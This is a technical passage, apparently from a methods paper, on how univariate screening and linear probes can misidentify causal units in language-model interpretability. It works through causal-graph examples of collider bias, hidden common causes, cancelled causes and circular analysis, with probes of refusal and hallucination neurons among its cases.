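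- In $X_2 \to X_1 \to R$, $X_2$ is a cause of the response but is irrelevant once $X_1$ is in the model.
- In $X_2 \to X_1 \leftarrow H \to R$, with $H$ unmeasured, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both relevant in decoding and neither is a cause.

The two analyses together support more conclusions than either alone. In the table, "direct" means the influence does not pass through another measured variable.

| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | If the condition is a randomized stimulus | If the condition is a response |
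| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | An effect, direct or indirect | Possibly a cause |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but supplies context | Not a cause, but supplies context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

Measurements that supply context are suppressor variables, which other neuroscientists had called confounds. Weichwald and colleagues object to the term "confounds" because these measurements do not invalidate the interpretation of the others and can even reveal something about the causal graph. A context measurement must influence another measurement or share a cause with one.

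Weichwald and colleagues tried the combined rules on brain recordings from 17 volunteers instructed either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They measured the strength of one brain rhythm in six sources. All six varied with the instruction, but only two, in sensorimotor and visual areas, were relevant in decoding. The researchers concluded that the instruction affects the other four only indirectly. This conclusion relies on accepting null results. One of the four had a p-value of 0.126, not far above the cut-off of 0.10, and the classifier was right in only 53% to 84% of trials, depending on the volunteer. With more data, some of the four might have proved relevant.

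### What a screened probe keeps

With unlimited data, a univariate screen passes exactly the units that are relevant in encoding and removes every unit that only supplies context. If the researcher has randomized the label, the units that pass are exactly those that the label influences. For randomized labels, the rule for encoding models therefore already contains the first half of Wu and Viallon's theorem on screening.

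The multivariate fit after screening is a decoding analysis of the units that passed the screen. It conditions on fewer units than an unscreened probe does, but a unit with zero weight must still be an indirect effect, while one with a non-zero weight may be direct or indirect. In the 19-molecule example, $M_3$ stayed in the screened signature although the exposure influences it only indirectly. A large weight in a screened probe is therefore not evidence that a unit is closer to the label than the others.

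### Labels that the experimenter sets

Probing labels can arise in at least three ways, and the rules apply differently to each. In the simplest case, the researcher chooses a value of the label and then writes a prompt to match:

$$S \to \text{text} \to X_1, \dots, X_p .$$

For each pair of events, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses one prompt about whether the first causes the second and a matching prompt about whether the second causes the first. Since every pair appears with both values of the label, its topic cannot be associated with the label. A unit that responds only to the topic would therefore fail a univariate screen, but a probe trained without screening could use it as context.

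The stimulus-based rules apply in full to such labels, but they establish less than one might hope, because the label influences everything in the text that changes with it. If the researcher always uses a certain word for one value of the label, the label does cause the activation of a unit that detects that word.

The label can affect the activations even if the network has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences with some success from the activations of a language model with random weights. The text determines an untrained network's activations too, so its units can pass a screen without being false positives.

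### Labels that someone adds to existing text

Many datasets consist of texts written for purposes other than the experiment. The benchmark in *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024), for example, uses film reviews labelled by sentiment, news articles labelled by topic and comments labelled by toxicity. Such a label has no influence on the network, so changing it in the dataset would leave every activation the same. The label and the activations are associated because both depend on the text.

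Let $Q$ be the property that the annotator judges, such as how favourable a review is, and let $U$ be some other property of the text. The graph for the two units $A_1 = Q + U$ and $A_2 = U + V$ is then

$$L \leftarrow Q \to A_1 \leftarrow U \to A_2 .$$

This is the earlier example with $Q$ in place of the label and $L$ as a noisy copy of $Q$. If the annotator's errors are independent of everything else, they do not change the units' covariances with the label, so the weights are still 2/3 and −1/3. The errors only worsen the fit, lowering $R^2$ from 2/3 to 1/3 when their variance is 1. Collider bias therefore arises, and a screen removes $A_2$, just as with a label that the experimenter sets.

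A "causal unit" here must mean one that $Q$ influences. If faithfulness holds, a unit that fails the screen is not causal. But a unit can pass without being causal, because nobody randomized $Q$. If $Q$ and $U$ have a common cause, such as the habits of the people who wrote the texts, $A_2$ is associated with the label and passes. Wu and Viallon rule this out by assuming that the researcher has measured all such causes and adjusts for them.

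### Labels that record the model's behaviour

If the label is something the model did, the response-based rules apply. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal as their main example. They argue that if a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, this shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer. A screen on a behaviour label can rule units out as causes but cannot establish that any unit is a cause.

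Another common label is whether the model's answer is wrong. *H-Neurons* (2025) predicts whether a response is a hallucination by fitting an $L_1$-penalized logistic regression to the contributions of all the neurons in a model. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the analysis on two small Gemma models with stricter labels. It draws ten answers to each question and keeps only the questions that the model gets right every time or wrong every time.

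Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the selected neurons affect the answers. Switching off the nine neurons the probe selected on trivia questions lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. They take this as confirmation that the selected neurons have a small causal effect. But if these neurons drove wrong answers, switching them off should have raised the share of correct ones.

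The timing of the measurement matters as well. Weichwald and colleagues note that in some experiments a response acts as a new stimulus, and they handle this by giving each variable a time:

$$\text{stimulus}_{t_0} \to \text{activity}_{t_1} \to \text{response}_{t_2} \to \text{stimulus}_{t_3} .$$

A language model processes each token it has generated before it generates the next, so its earlier output can affect its later activations. Activations at the last token of the question come before the answer, while those on the answer tokens come after at least part of it. The hallucination studies use both kinds of token. Suppose a unit responds to names that do not fit the question. If the model has just written such a name, the wrong answer has caused the activation, and the response-based rules no longer apply.

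A single experiment can also have both kinds of label. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) gives an example in which researchers randomize whether volunteers drink alcoholic or alcohol-free beer, then measure brain activity and reaction time. The equivalent for a language model is to write harmful and harmless prompts, record the units' activations and note which prompts the model refuses. Units associated with harmfulness are effects of it, and units not associated with refusal are not causes of refusal. Units associated with both are candidates for carrying the effect of harmfulness on refusal. If the model refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one, the two labels are identical, so each unit has the same association with both. An association then shows that harmfulness influences a unit, but not whether the unit influences refusal.

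### Hidden common causes within a network

Wu and Viallon correctly note that the collider bias they describe does not arise when the features cause the phenotype, provided that the researcher has measured every common cause. A response that comes after all the units has no effects among them, and therefore no co-parents, so its Markov blanket contains only its direct causes. With unlimited data, a probe selects exactly those units whether or not the units are screened first, since direct causes also pass the screen.

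The remark is false when there is a hidden common cause. In Weichwald and colleagues' graph $X_2 \to X_1 \leftarrow H \to R$, where $H$ is hidden, the response $R$ is not an effect of $X_1$, but $X_1$ is still a collider. Holding $X_1$ fixed makes $X_2$ informative about $H$, and therefore about $R$.

Hidden common causes are hard to avoid in a transformer. The vector that runs between layers passes around each perceptron as well as through it, so information can reach the output without going through any neuron in the layer under study. Attention can also bring in information from other tokens. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that an earlier layer may encode another concept that influences both the recorded activations and the model's refusal.

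Let $H$ be harmful intent in a prompt and $U$ the amount of crime vocabulary. Suppose one neuron, $A_1 = H + U$, responds to both, and another in the same layer, $A_2 = U + V$, responds to the vocabulary but not to the intent, where $V$ is other variation. All sources of variation are independent and have variance 1. Neurons in the same layer don't affect each other, so $A_1$ and $A_2$ are correlated only because both depend on $U$. Whether a screen removes $A_2$ depends on how the refusal score $R$ arises.

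| How the refusal score arises | Does $A_2$ pass the screen? | Weights without a screen | Weights with a screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $R = H + \text{noise}$ | No | 2/3 and −1/3 | 1/2 for $A_1$ |
| $R = A_1 + \text{noise}$ | Yes | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| $R = A_1 + H + \text{noise}$ | Yes | 5/3 and −1/3 | 5/3 and −1/3 |

$A_2$ never influences refusal. In the first row, where harmful intent reaches the output by another route, $A_1$ doesn't influence refusal either. The screen removes $A_2$ but keeps $A_1$, although neither is causal in that row. Wu and Viallon allow for molecules that are only proxies for causes, and $A_1$ is a proxy for $H$. $A_2$ is not a proxy for any cause of refusal, yet the unscreened probe gives it a weight.

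The screen fails in the last row because $A_1$ influences refusal. Crime vocabulary now raises the refusal score through $A_1$, so $A_2$ is associated with refusal through the fork at $U$ and passes the screen. Once both units are in the probe, holding $A_1$ fixed also opens the path through $H$, and $A_2$ keeps its weight of −1/3. In this example, the screen removes the context unit $A_2$ only when $A_1$, the unit that $A_2$ corrects, has no influence on the behaviour.

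Recording more of the network can close some of the hidden routes. The hallucination studies use the neurons of all layers, but these still leave out information that travels only through attention. Recording the whole vector between two layers at every token would close every hidden route from earlier layers to the next token, because the later layers compute that token from those vectors alone. But the coordinates of those vectors are not neurons or latents, and each token in the prompt would have thousands of them.

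### Faithfulness in a deterministic network

The rules also assume faithfulness, which is more doubtful for a neural network than for a brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a network and a distribution of inputs as a causal model, with the activations as its variables and the computation graph as its causal graph. All the randomness in this causal model comes from the inputs. The text determines every activation in the pass over it, although the network may still sample its next word.

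*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a small example of the trouble this causes. In the chain $X \to Y \to Z$, suppose that $Y$ is a function of $X$ with no noise. Then $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given $X$, even though $Y$ influences $Z$ directly. A standard algorithm for inferring graphs from independences would leave $Z$ unconnected to either variable. The usual argument that violations of faithfulness would be a coincidence does not apply to the network, because it is deterministic whatever its weights are.

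A transformer layer often has several times as many neurons as its input vector has entries. In principle, the values of all but one neuron will then usually determine the input vector, and therefore the value of the remaining neuron. A sufficiently flexible decoder would lose no information if any one neuron were removed, so every neuron is irrelevant in decoding, even if the layer as a whole determines the label. The combined rules would then classify every neuron that varies with a randomized label as an indirect effect. But neurons in the same layer do not influence one another, so the label cannot affect one of them through another.

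Linear probes avoid this extreme case because most of the relationships between neurons are nonlinear and a linear probe cannot use them. However, a zero weight then no longer establishes independence. Weichwald and colleagues point out that linear models test only for correlation, which is generally equivalent to dependence only if all the variables are jointly normal.

Determinism is much less of a problem for the screen. If a randomized label does not influence a unit, the Markov condition alone implies that the two are independent, and that condition holds with or without noise. Such units therefore still fail the screen, which needs faithfulness only to keep the units that the label does influence. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists "exclusive or" relationships and cancelling paths among the ways faithfulness can fail, and these can hide a real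 effect from a univariate test. Suppose half of a set of reviews are about food and half about service, half of each kind are favourable, and a unit fires only on favourable food reviews and unfavourable service reviews. The unit then fires on half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones, so it fails the screen, although changing any review from favourable to unfavourable would change its activation.

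### Interchangeable units

Near-duplicates are a milder form of determinism, and probably a more common problem for linear probes. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) says they are to be expected wherever several variables measure almost the same thing, such as neighbouring points on a climate grid. Suppose two units are exact copies and respond to the label. Both pass the screen, but each is redundant given the other. A ridge penalty divides the weight equally between them, while an $L_1$ penalty is the same however the weight is split. A screened signature then need not include every measured child of the exposure, so the second half of Wu and Viallon's theorem, which says that it does, fails.

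Cavus and colleagues found signs of this in their hallucination neurons. Of the 22 neurons that their probes selected in one model across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with a neuron outside the selected set. When they refitted the probe on resampled data, the selected sets shared on average 0.45 to 0.69 of all neurons in either set, depending on the dataset. Neurons correlated at 0.7 are far from duplicates, since one linearly accounts for only half of the other's variance. With 348,160 candidates, a random neuron might well be that strongly correlated with another one too. The unstable selection is better evidence that the probe was selecting among nearly equivalent neurons, although noise in small samples also makes selection unstable.

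*Neuron Empirical Gradient* found redundancy on a larger scale in Llama2-7B. It ranked the model's neurons by how well their estimated effects on the output indicated the right answer to a task, then built classifiers from successive sets of 64 neurons. Accuracy fell only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked sets did better than random guessing. Many neurons therefore carry some of the relevant information, but the fall in accuracy means they are not fully interchangeable.

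Units can also have interchangeable effects on the output. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines six neurons linked to the use of "an" before a vowel. The experiment switched off almost all the other perceptron neurons in the same layers and tried all 64 subsets of the six. One particular neuron, together with any one of four others in the group, was enough to keep the model's predictions fairly close to normal.

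This kind of redundancy hides causes from experiments as well as probes. If $A$ and $B$ are both copies of $X$, and the output is "$A$ or $B$", switching off only one of them doesn't change the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that experiments changing one component at a time will systematically miss such causes. An unscreened probe may give $A$ or $B$ zero weight, but both pass a univariate screen.

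Two variables can be interchangeable for predicting a label without being copies of each other. The Markov blanket is unique if the data have the intersection property. Roughly, this means that if $A$ adds nothing about the label once $B$ is known, and $B$ adds nothing once $A$ is known, then neither is informative at all. Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, notes that the property holds whenever every combination of values is possible, and shows how it can fail otherwise. In his example, $A$ and $B$ are either both clearly positive or both clearly negative, and $X$ depends only on their shared sign. Either variable alone predicts $X$ as well as possible, and we cannot tell from the data which of them influences it.

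Sparse-autoencoder latents could easily behave like this. Suppose two latents fire on the same half of the texts, and the label depends only on whether they fire. If their strengths are independent and exponentially distributed when they fire, the correlation between them is only 1/3, so a correlation threshold of 0.7 would not detect the problem. Yet either latent contains all the information about the label, so there are two Markov blankets with one latent each. A linear probe would give the two latents equal weights, because it cannot convert a latent's strength into whether it fired.

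More data does not always solve the problem. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, proved that the signatures that predict as well as possible and contain nothing redundant are exactly the minimal Markov blankets. They searched for such signatures in simulated gene-expression data modelled on real measurements. The number they found fell at first as the sample grew, but with 4,500 or more observations it stayed between 160 and 644.

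Only some of these signatures have a causal interpretation. In a small example from the same paper, the sets $\{A, C\}$ and $\{B, C\}$ predict a phenotype equally well, but $A$ is a cause of it and $B$ is not. *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults* treats the variables that appear in every equivalent blanket as the most plausible causes, but notes that some may be non-causal if there are hidden common causes. In the small example, this approach would select $C$ but miss $A$. Taking every variable that appears in any blanket would include $A$, but also $B$.

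If the experimenter randomized the label, a researcher can avoid this choice by reporting every unit that passes the screen, because all the interchangeable units on that list are effects of the label. But if the label is a behaviour, both $A$ and $B$ would pass, and only intervening on each could show which of them influences the behaviour.

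## When screening fails to remove non-causal units or adds them

Wu and Viallon guarantee that a screened signature contains only units the label influences if the researcher adjusts for every common cause, nobody has filtered the texts by a common effect, the data show no accidental independences, and the sample is unlimited. We can change small linear examples to see what happens when one of these conditions fails. As before, every independent source of variation has variance 1 unless it is a coin toss.

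### Correlated concepts

In the two-unit example, with $A_1 = E + U$ and $A_2 = U + V$, the screen removes $A_2$ because the label $E$ and the nuisance $U$ are independent. Concepts in real texts are rarely independent. Suppose $E$ and $U$ are correlated at $\rho = 0.3$, perhaps because people who write favourable reviews also tend to write about food. $A_2$ then has a correlation of $0.3/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.21$ with the label, so it passes the screen if there are enough texts. With a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 units, it has an even chance of passing at about 470 texts.

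A probe on both units has the weights

$$w_1 = \frac{2-\rho}{3-\rho}, \qquad w_2 = -\frac{1-\rho}{3-\rho},$$

which are 0.63 and −0.26 here. $A_2$ is more active when the label is high, yet its weight is negative. The data are at fault for letting $A_2$ through the screen, and the probe is at fault for the sign, because it holds $A_1$ fixed.

| Correlation of $E$ and $U$ | Correlation of $A_2$ with the label | Weight of $A_2$ | Correlation of the probe's output with $E$ on new texts where $E$ and $U$ are independent |
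| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | −0.05 | 0.74 |

$A_2$ is a non-causal unit if $E$ and $U$ are correlated only because they share a cause. But if the label influences the nuisance, $A_2$ is an effect of the label, and the screen correctly keeps it. Both cases produce the same correlations.

A researcher who has recorded $U$ can include it in each single-unit regression, which brings the coefficient of $A_2$ back to zero. Adjusting for an imperfect record helps less. If the record is $U$ plus an error of variance 1, the correlation between $A_2$ and the label falls only from 0.21 to 0.13.

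Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured how much correlations between concepts harm their recovery in language models. They generated sentences from a grammar, so they knew each one's voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They then repeated some sentences more than others to vary the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain from 0 to 1. They trained logistic probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

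Mueller and colleagues took from each autoencoder the latent that correlated most with a concept in the training data, which amounts to a univariate screen that keeps one unit. They scored that latent, or the probe's output, by its correlation with the concept on 1,007 test sentences where the concepts were uncorrelated. The probes' scores held steady up to a training correlation of 0.5 and then fell, with a sharp drop from 0.9. Up to 0.9, the probes still did better than every autoencoder. The score of one kind of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of activations, stayed level up to a correlation of 1. Results were similar when the past tense was correlated with the passive voice instead.

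Mueller and colleagues conclude that, with the best architecture, researchers may not need to worry about spurious correlates unless the correlation is nearly complete. This is reasonable for detecting a concept, but not for choosing units. In the two-unit example, the probe's output also barely gets worse up to a correlation of 0.5 (last column of the table), but $A_2$ passes an ideal screen at any correlation above zero. Good recovery on uncorrelated test sentences therefore doesn't guarantee that all the selected units are causal.

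The same experiments tested whether the top latent for a concept controls that concept alone. Mueller and colleagues set each top latent to five times its maximum activation and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept. They scored selectivity as the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in the others. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three kinds of autoencoder in two models, so the side effects together exceeded the intended effect. Correlation in the training data does not seem to be the main reason, because raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased average selectivity in four of the six comparisons and decreased it in two.

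### Filtered texts

Concepts that are independent in the original texts can become correlated when a researcher discards some of the texts. Let $E$ and $U$ be independent fair coins, and suppose she keeps only texts where at least one of them is 1. Then $U$ must be 1 whenever $E$ is 0, and the correlation between them is −1/2.

With the same two units as before, the filter has these effects:

| Texts | Correlation of $A_2$ with the label | Weights of $A_1$ and $A_2$ without a screen |
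| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0 | 5/9 and −1/9 |
| At least one of $E$ and $U$ is 1 | −0.21 | 4/7 and −1/7 |

$A_2$ passes the screen on the filtered texts, so the screened probe is identical to the unscreened one. The screen and the probe both describe these texts correctly, but the texts no longer represent the original population. Randomizing the label doesn't help, because the filtering happens afterwards and undoes the randomization.

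Keeping only the prompts that a model answers correctly is a filter of this kind. Let $E$ be whether a question concerns a famous person and $U$ whether the prompt contains a hint. Suppose the model answers correctly 20% of the time with neither, 80% with one and 95% with both. By the formula of Gkatzionis and colleagues, the odds ratio between fame and hints among the correct answers is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.80 \times 0.80} \approx 0.30 .$$

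A unit that detects hints would therefore be associated with fame and could pass a screen for it. This association would disappear among the wrong answers. Fame and a hint each divide the chance of a wrong answer by four, from 80% with neither to 20% with one and 5% with both, so the odds ratio between them among wrong answers is exactly 1.

A filter can also affect units that are only loosely connected to it. Munafò and colleagues simulated a genetic score that influences a trait, along with an outcome unrelated to either. The trait and the outcome both affected who took part. About 500,000 of 9 million people participated. In the most extreme scenario, the score explained 9% of the trait's variance, and each standard deviation of the trait or the outcome changed the odds of being missing by a factor of 1.8. The average coefficient between score and outcome was −0.008, but all 100 simulated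 studies had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. A unit with an association that small would hardly matter in a probe, but a screen based on significance would keep it.

A British birth cohort provides a possible real example of collider bias. In the full cohort, a genetic risk score for smoking had no clear association with whether a mother had a degree, with an odds ratio of 1.01. In a subsample of families with enough DNA samples, the odds ratio was 1.20. Collider bias is a plausible explanation because smokers were less likely to be in the subsample and mothers with degrees were more likely to be. The evidence is weak, though, since the p-value was 0.03.

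Running the screen before the filter would remove $A_2$ in the example. But the researcher may have filtered out wrong answers to study prompts about facts the model has learned, and a screen on all prompts could discard a unit that responds to the label only on those prompts.

### A lost blocker

Screening can also mislead when the data are sound. Suppose a probe combines units from several layers. $M$ is a unit in an early layer that the label doesn't influence, $C$ is in a middle layer and $D$ is in a late one:

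$$C = E + M, \qquad D = C + M + \text{noise}.$$

The label influences $D$ only through $C$. A probe on all three units recovers the label exactly, as $C - M$, and gives $D$ no weight.

| Units in the probe | Weight of $C$ | Weight of $M$ | Weight of $D$ | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $C$, $M$, $D$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| $C$, $D$ | 1 | dropped | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| $C$ | 1/2 | dropped | not included | 1/2 |

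The screen drops $M$ because it is independent of the label, and keeps $C$ and $D$. Holding $C$ fixed then opens the path $E \to C \leftarrow M \to D$, which the probe cannot block without $M$. The probe uses $D$ as a noisy substitute for $M$, so an indirect effect looks direct and has the wrong sign.

The screen causes the error, since the unscreened probe correctly gives $D$ a weight of zero. Both surviving units are still effects of the label, as Wu and Viallon's second theorem requires. Under the rules of Weichwald and colleagues, the researcher can conclude from the zero weight that $D$ is only an indirect effect of a randomized label. She cannot conclude this from the nonzero weight after screening, but she makes a false claim only if she takes that weight as proof of a direct effect.

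In a probe on a single layer, this comparison can go the other way. Units in the same layer don't influence one another, so $D$ could not receive the label through $C$. It would have to be $E + 2M + \text{noise}$, computed from earlier activations. Its variance and covariances would not change, and neither would any weight in the table. But no other unit in the probe would lie between the label and $D$, so the unscreened probe's zero weight on $D$ would wrongly suggest an indirect effect.

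### A cancelled cause of behaviour

The most damaging case arises when the label is something the model does. Let $Y$ be a refusal score, $V$ some other property of the prompt, and

$$A_1 = V - A_2, \qquad Y = A_1 + A_2, \qquad A_3 = A_2 + V + \text{noise}.$$

$A_2$ raises $Y$ directly and lowers it by the same amount through $A_1$. $A_3$ depends on $A_2$ and $V$ but does not affect any other variable. A regression of $Y$ on all three units gives the weights (1, 1, 0), which equal their direct effects.

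The two effects of $A_2$ cancel, so $Y$ equals $V$ and is independent of $A_2$. The screen therefore drops $A_2$ but keeps $A_3$, which is associated with $Y$ because both depend on $V$. The probe on the remaining units gives $A_1$ a weight of 1/2 and $A_3$ a weight of 1/3. Screening has removed $A_2$, a direct cause of the behaviour, and led the probe to give weight to $A_3$, which is not a cause.

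Removing $A_2$ might be defended because its total effect is zero. Overwriting $A_2$ and letting the later layers respond would not change $Y$, and finding its direct effect would require also holding $A_1$ fixed. This defence doesn't apply to $A_3$, which has neither a total nor a direct effect. The screen fails because it relies on faithfulness to detect causes, and exact cancellation violates faithfulness.

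In a finite sample, screening can miss a causal unit even if the cancellation is not exact. If $A_1 = V - 0.9A_2$, the correlation between $A_2$ and $Y$ is about 0.1. With a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 units, it would take about 2,200 texts to give $A_2$ an even chance of passing, although its direct effect is as large as that of $A_1$.

Here, screening introduces an error into a regression that would otherwise be correct. In the earlier refusal example with a hidden common cause, by contrast, a context unit passed the screen but would have received the same weight without screening.

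### When a screen keeps every relevant unit

Statisticians have found conditions under which a screen keeps units like $A_2$. Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, study a linear model with $p$ standardized predictors, $Y = \beta_1X_1 + \dots + \beta_pX_p + \varepsilon$. Their screen keeps the $d$ predictors with the largest absolute correlations with $Y$. When $Y$ is a label with two equally common classes, ranking by correlation is the same as ranking by a two-sample t-statistic. For a sample of size $n$, they suggest $d = n-1$ or $d = n/\log n$, so a screen on 200 texts would keep 199 or 37 units.

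A screen has the sure screening property if the probability that it keeps every predictor with a non-zero $\beta_i$ tends to 1 as the sample grows. Fan and Lv prove this under four conditions:

- The number of predictors exceeds the sample size but does not grow too fast. Its logarithm can grow at most as a power of $n$ below $1 - 2\kappa$, where $\kappa$ describes how quickly the weakest signal may shrink.
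- The predictors, once transformed to be uncorrelated, have a spherically symmetric distribution whose sample variation is well behaved, as normal variables do. The noise $\varepsilon$ is normal.
- Every relevant predictor has a large enough coefficient and a large enough marginal association:

$$|\beta_i| \ge \frac{c_2}{n^{\kappa}}, \qquad \left|\text{Cov}\!\left(\frac{Y}{\beta_i}, X_i\right)\right| \ge c_3 > 0 .$$

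- The predictors are not too strongly correlated as a group. The largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix grows no faster than $n^{\tau}$.

If $2\kappa + \tau < 1$, a screen can keep fewer than $n$ predictors and still have the property. The screen must keep more predictors when signals are weaker or correlations are stronger.

The second inequality rules out both the cancelled cause, whose covariance with $Y$ is zero, and the suppressor in the original two-unit example. "Relevant" here means having a non-zero weight in the joint regression, so by Fan and Lv's standard a screen that drops the suppressor has made a mistake. Wu and Viallon agree with Fan and Lv about what a screen does but want the list for a different purpose, and by their standard the screen is meant to drop the suppressor.

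Sparse-autoencoder latents are unlikely to meet all four conditions. A latent that is zero on most texts doesn't have a spherically symmetric distribution. Shared correlation is also a problem, because if every pair of units has correlation $r$, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is $1 + (p-1)r$. This grows in proportion to $p$, which is faster than the theorem allows because $p$ exceeds $n$.

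Screening can still work without the guarantee. Fan and Lv simulated 1,000 predictors with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, three of which influenced the response equally. They then added a fourth relevant predictor, with a coefficient about twice as large as the others, and chose the correlations so that this predictor was uncorrelated with the response. The table shows the share of 200 simulated datasets in which each method kept every relevant predictor.

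| Relevant predictors | Sample size | One screen | Lasso on all predictors | Repeated screens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three, all visible to a screen | 20 | 14.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Three, all visible to a screen | 50 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Three, all visible to a screen | 70 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Four, one of them cancelled | 20, 50 or 70 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The lasso missed the cancelled predictor as consistently as the screen did, so skipping the screen does not guarantee finding such a unit when predictors greatly outnumber examples.

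The last column is for an iterated version of the screen. After each screen, it fits a penalized regression to the predictors that passed and subtracts the fitted values from the response. It then screens the remaining predictors against the residuals. *Ultrahigh dimensional variable selection (2008)* describes the method as a remedy for predictors that are marginally uncorrelated but jointly correlated with the response.

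Iteration would reverse three of the decisions that a single screen makes in the examples above:

| Example | Unit the screen drops | Its correlation with the left-over response | Result of adding it back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original two-unit example | $A_2$ | −0.50 | The suppressor returns to the probe |
| Lost blocker | $M$ | −0.58 | $D$ correctly gets zero weight, but $M$ gets −1 |
| Cancelled cause | $A_2$ | 0.41 | The weights are correct again |

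A researcher who wants to find the causes of a behaviour has good reason to iterate the screen. If she instead wants the units that a label influences, iterating brings back the context units that a single screen had removed.

A strong ridge penalty is a compromise, because it makes a probe behave partly like a screened one. Fan and Lv point out that as the penalty $\lambda$ grows, the ranking of ridge weights approaches the ranking of marginal correlations, so their screen is a ridge regression with an infinite penalty. In the original example, the weight of $A_2$ relative to that of $A_1$ is $-1/(2+\lambda)$, which shrinks from −1/2 without a penalty to −1/12 when $\lambda = 10$.

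### Fixed cut-offs and weak units

Many interpretability studies keep the $k$ best units instead of using a significance test. With a fixed $k$, more data improves the ranking but does not change how many units are kept. If the label influences 40 of 16,384 latents and $k$ is 128, at least 88 latents that the label does not influence pass at any sample size. If the label influences 500 latents, at least 372 of them fail.

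The extra places do little harm if the other latents have no association with the label. Latents then get places by chance, and any particular suppressor has only about a 0.5% chance of getting one. If 625 of the latents were suppressors, matching the number of step-brothers in Wu and Viallon, about three would get places. The harm is greater when concepts are correlated, because a unit like $A_2$, with a true correlation of 0.21, will outrank nearly all the unrelated latents once there are enough texts.

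Units that mostly repeat one another can also fill the list. Fan and Lv's simulation has three relevant predictors. If a fourth were added with a coefficient of 1, independent of the rest, its covariance with the response would be only 1. Each irrelevant predictor has a covariance of 7.5 because it is correlated with the three strong predictors. A ranking would therefore put the added predictor below all 997 irrelevant ones, even with unlimited data.

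A short list is risky for autoencoder latents too. Mueller and colleagues found that probes generally needed about ten latents to come close to their best performance, even for concepts as simple as tense. With one common type of autoencoder, performance was still rising at 50. In Pythia-70M, they also found that ranking by the weights of an $L_1$ probe was better than difference-of-means ranking for short lists, but the difference of means generally overtook it between five and ten units. Gurnee and colleagues had found the opposite order, so neither ranking is clearly better at a given length.

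Significance tests avoid the fixed length but miss weak units. Suppose a unit's class means differ by 0.2 standard deviations and there are 100 texts in each class. The unit passes an uncorrected 5% test about 29% of the time, but less than 0.1% of the time after a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 units. The corrected test would need about 1,090 texts in each class to have an even chance of detecting it.

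Suppose a hundred such units jointly represent a concept, each with independent noise. Together they classify 84% of texts correctly. The corrected screen would usually discard all hundred, and the researcher might conclude that the layer doesn't encode the concept. A negative result from the screen is therefore no evidence that the concept is absent, although an unscreened probe would also have difficulty finding these units among 16,384 latents with only 200 texts.

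### Screening and evaluating on the same data

With many units and few texts, some units will correlate with the label by chance. If none of 16,384 latents has any relation to a label, the largest correlation in 200 texts will typically be about 0.28, which is more than the true correlation of $A_2$ in the correlated example.

Screening gives misleading results when a researcher tests her chosen units on the texts she used to choose them. Suppose she assigns labels at random, picks the 16 best latents using all 200 texts, and then cross-validates a probe on those 16. Cross-validation tests the probe on texts held out from fitting, but those texts already helped to choose the latents. By a rough calculation, the probe would appear to be right about 80% of the time, although its accuracy on new texts would be 50%.

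Neuroscientists call this circular analysis or "double dipping". Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, warn that it distorts descriptive statistics and invalidates significance tests unless the results are inherently independent of the selection. A simulation on the website of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge selects a brain region where activity is higher in condition A than in condition D, then compares A with B, which have the same true activity. The selection favours places where noise raised A, so A also appears higher than B, with a p-value below 0.01. The difference disappears when the simulation uses independent data to choose the region.

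Selection also exaggerates real effects. In the example with 100 texts in each class, a unit with a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations can pass the corrected test only if its observed difference is at least 0.66, so any such unit that passes looks more than three times as strong as it is. On new texts, its difference would average 0.2.

Reusing data in this way is a selection effect, but it differs from the collider bias that gives $A_2$ its weight. The weight of −1/3 in the original example is structural, so it persists in a new sample and improves predictions there. A unit that passed by luck has no underlying association, so it does not improve predictions on new texts. A held-out test set can therefore reveal lucky units, but a suppressor will still improve predictions on it. If the researcher drew and filtered the test texts in the same way as the training texts, the test set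 will also contain the associations produced by correlated concepts and filtering.

Selecting units by their scores formally resembles collider bias. A unit's score is a common effect of its true association with the label and its sampling error, so these two tend to be negatively related among high-scoring units. But this collider is in a population of units, whereas collider bias in a probe concerns a population of texts. Selection on the score explains why the surviving units' scores are too high, but it creates no association between the label and a nuisance.

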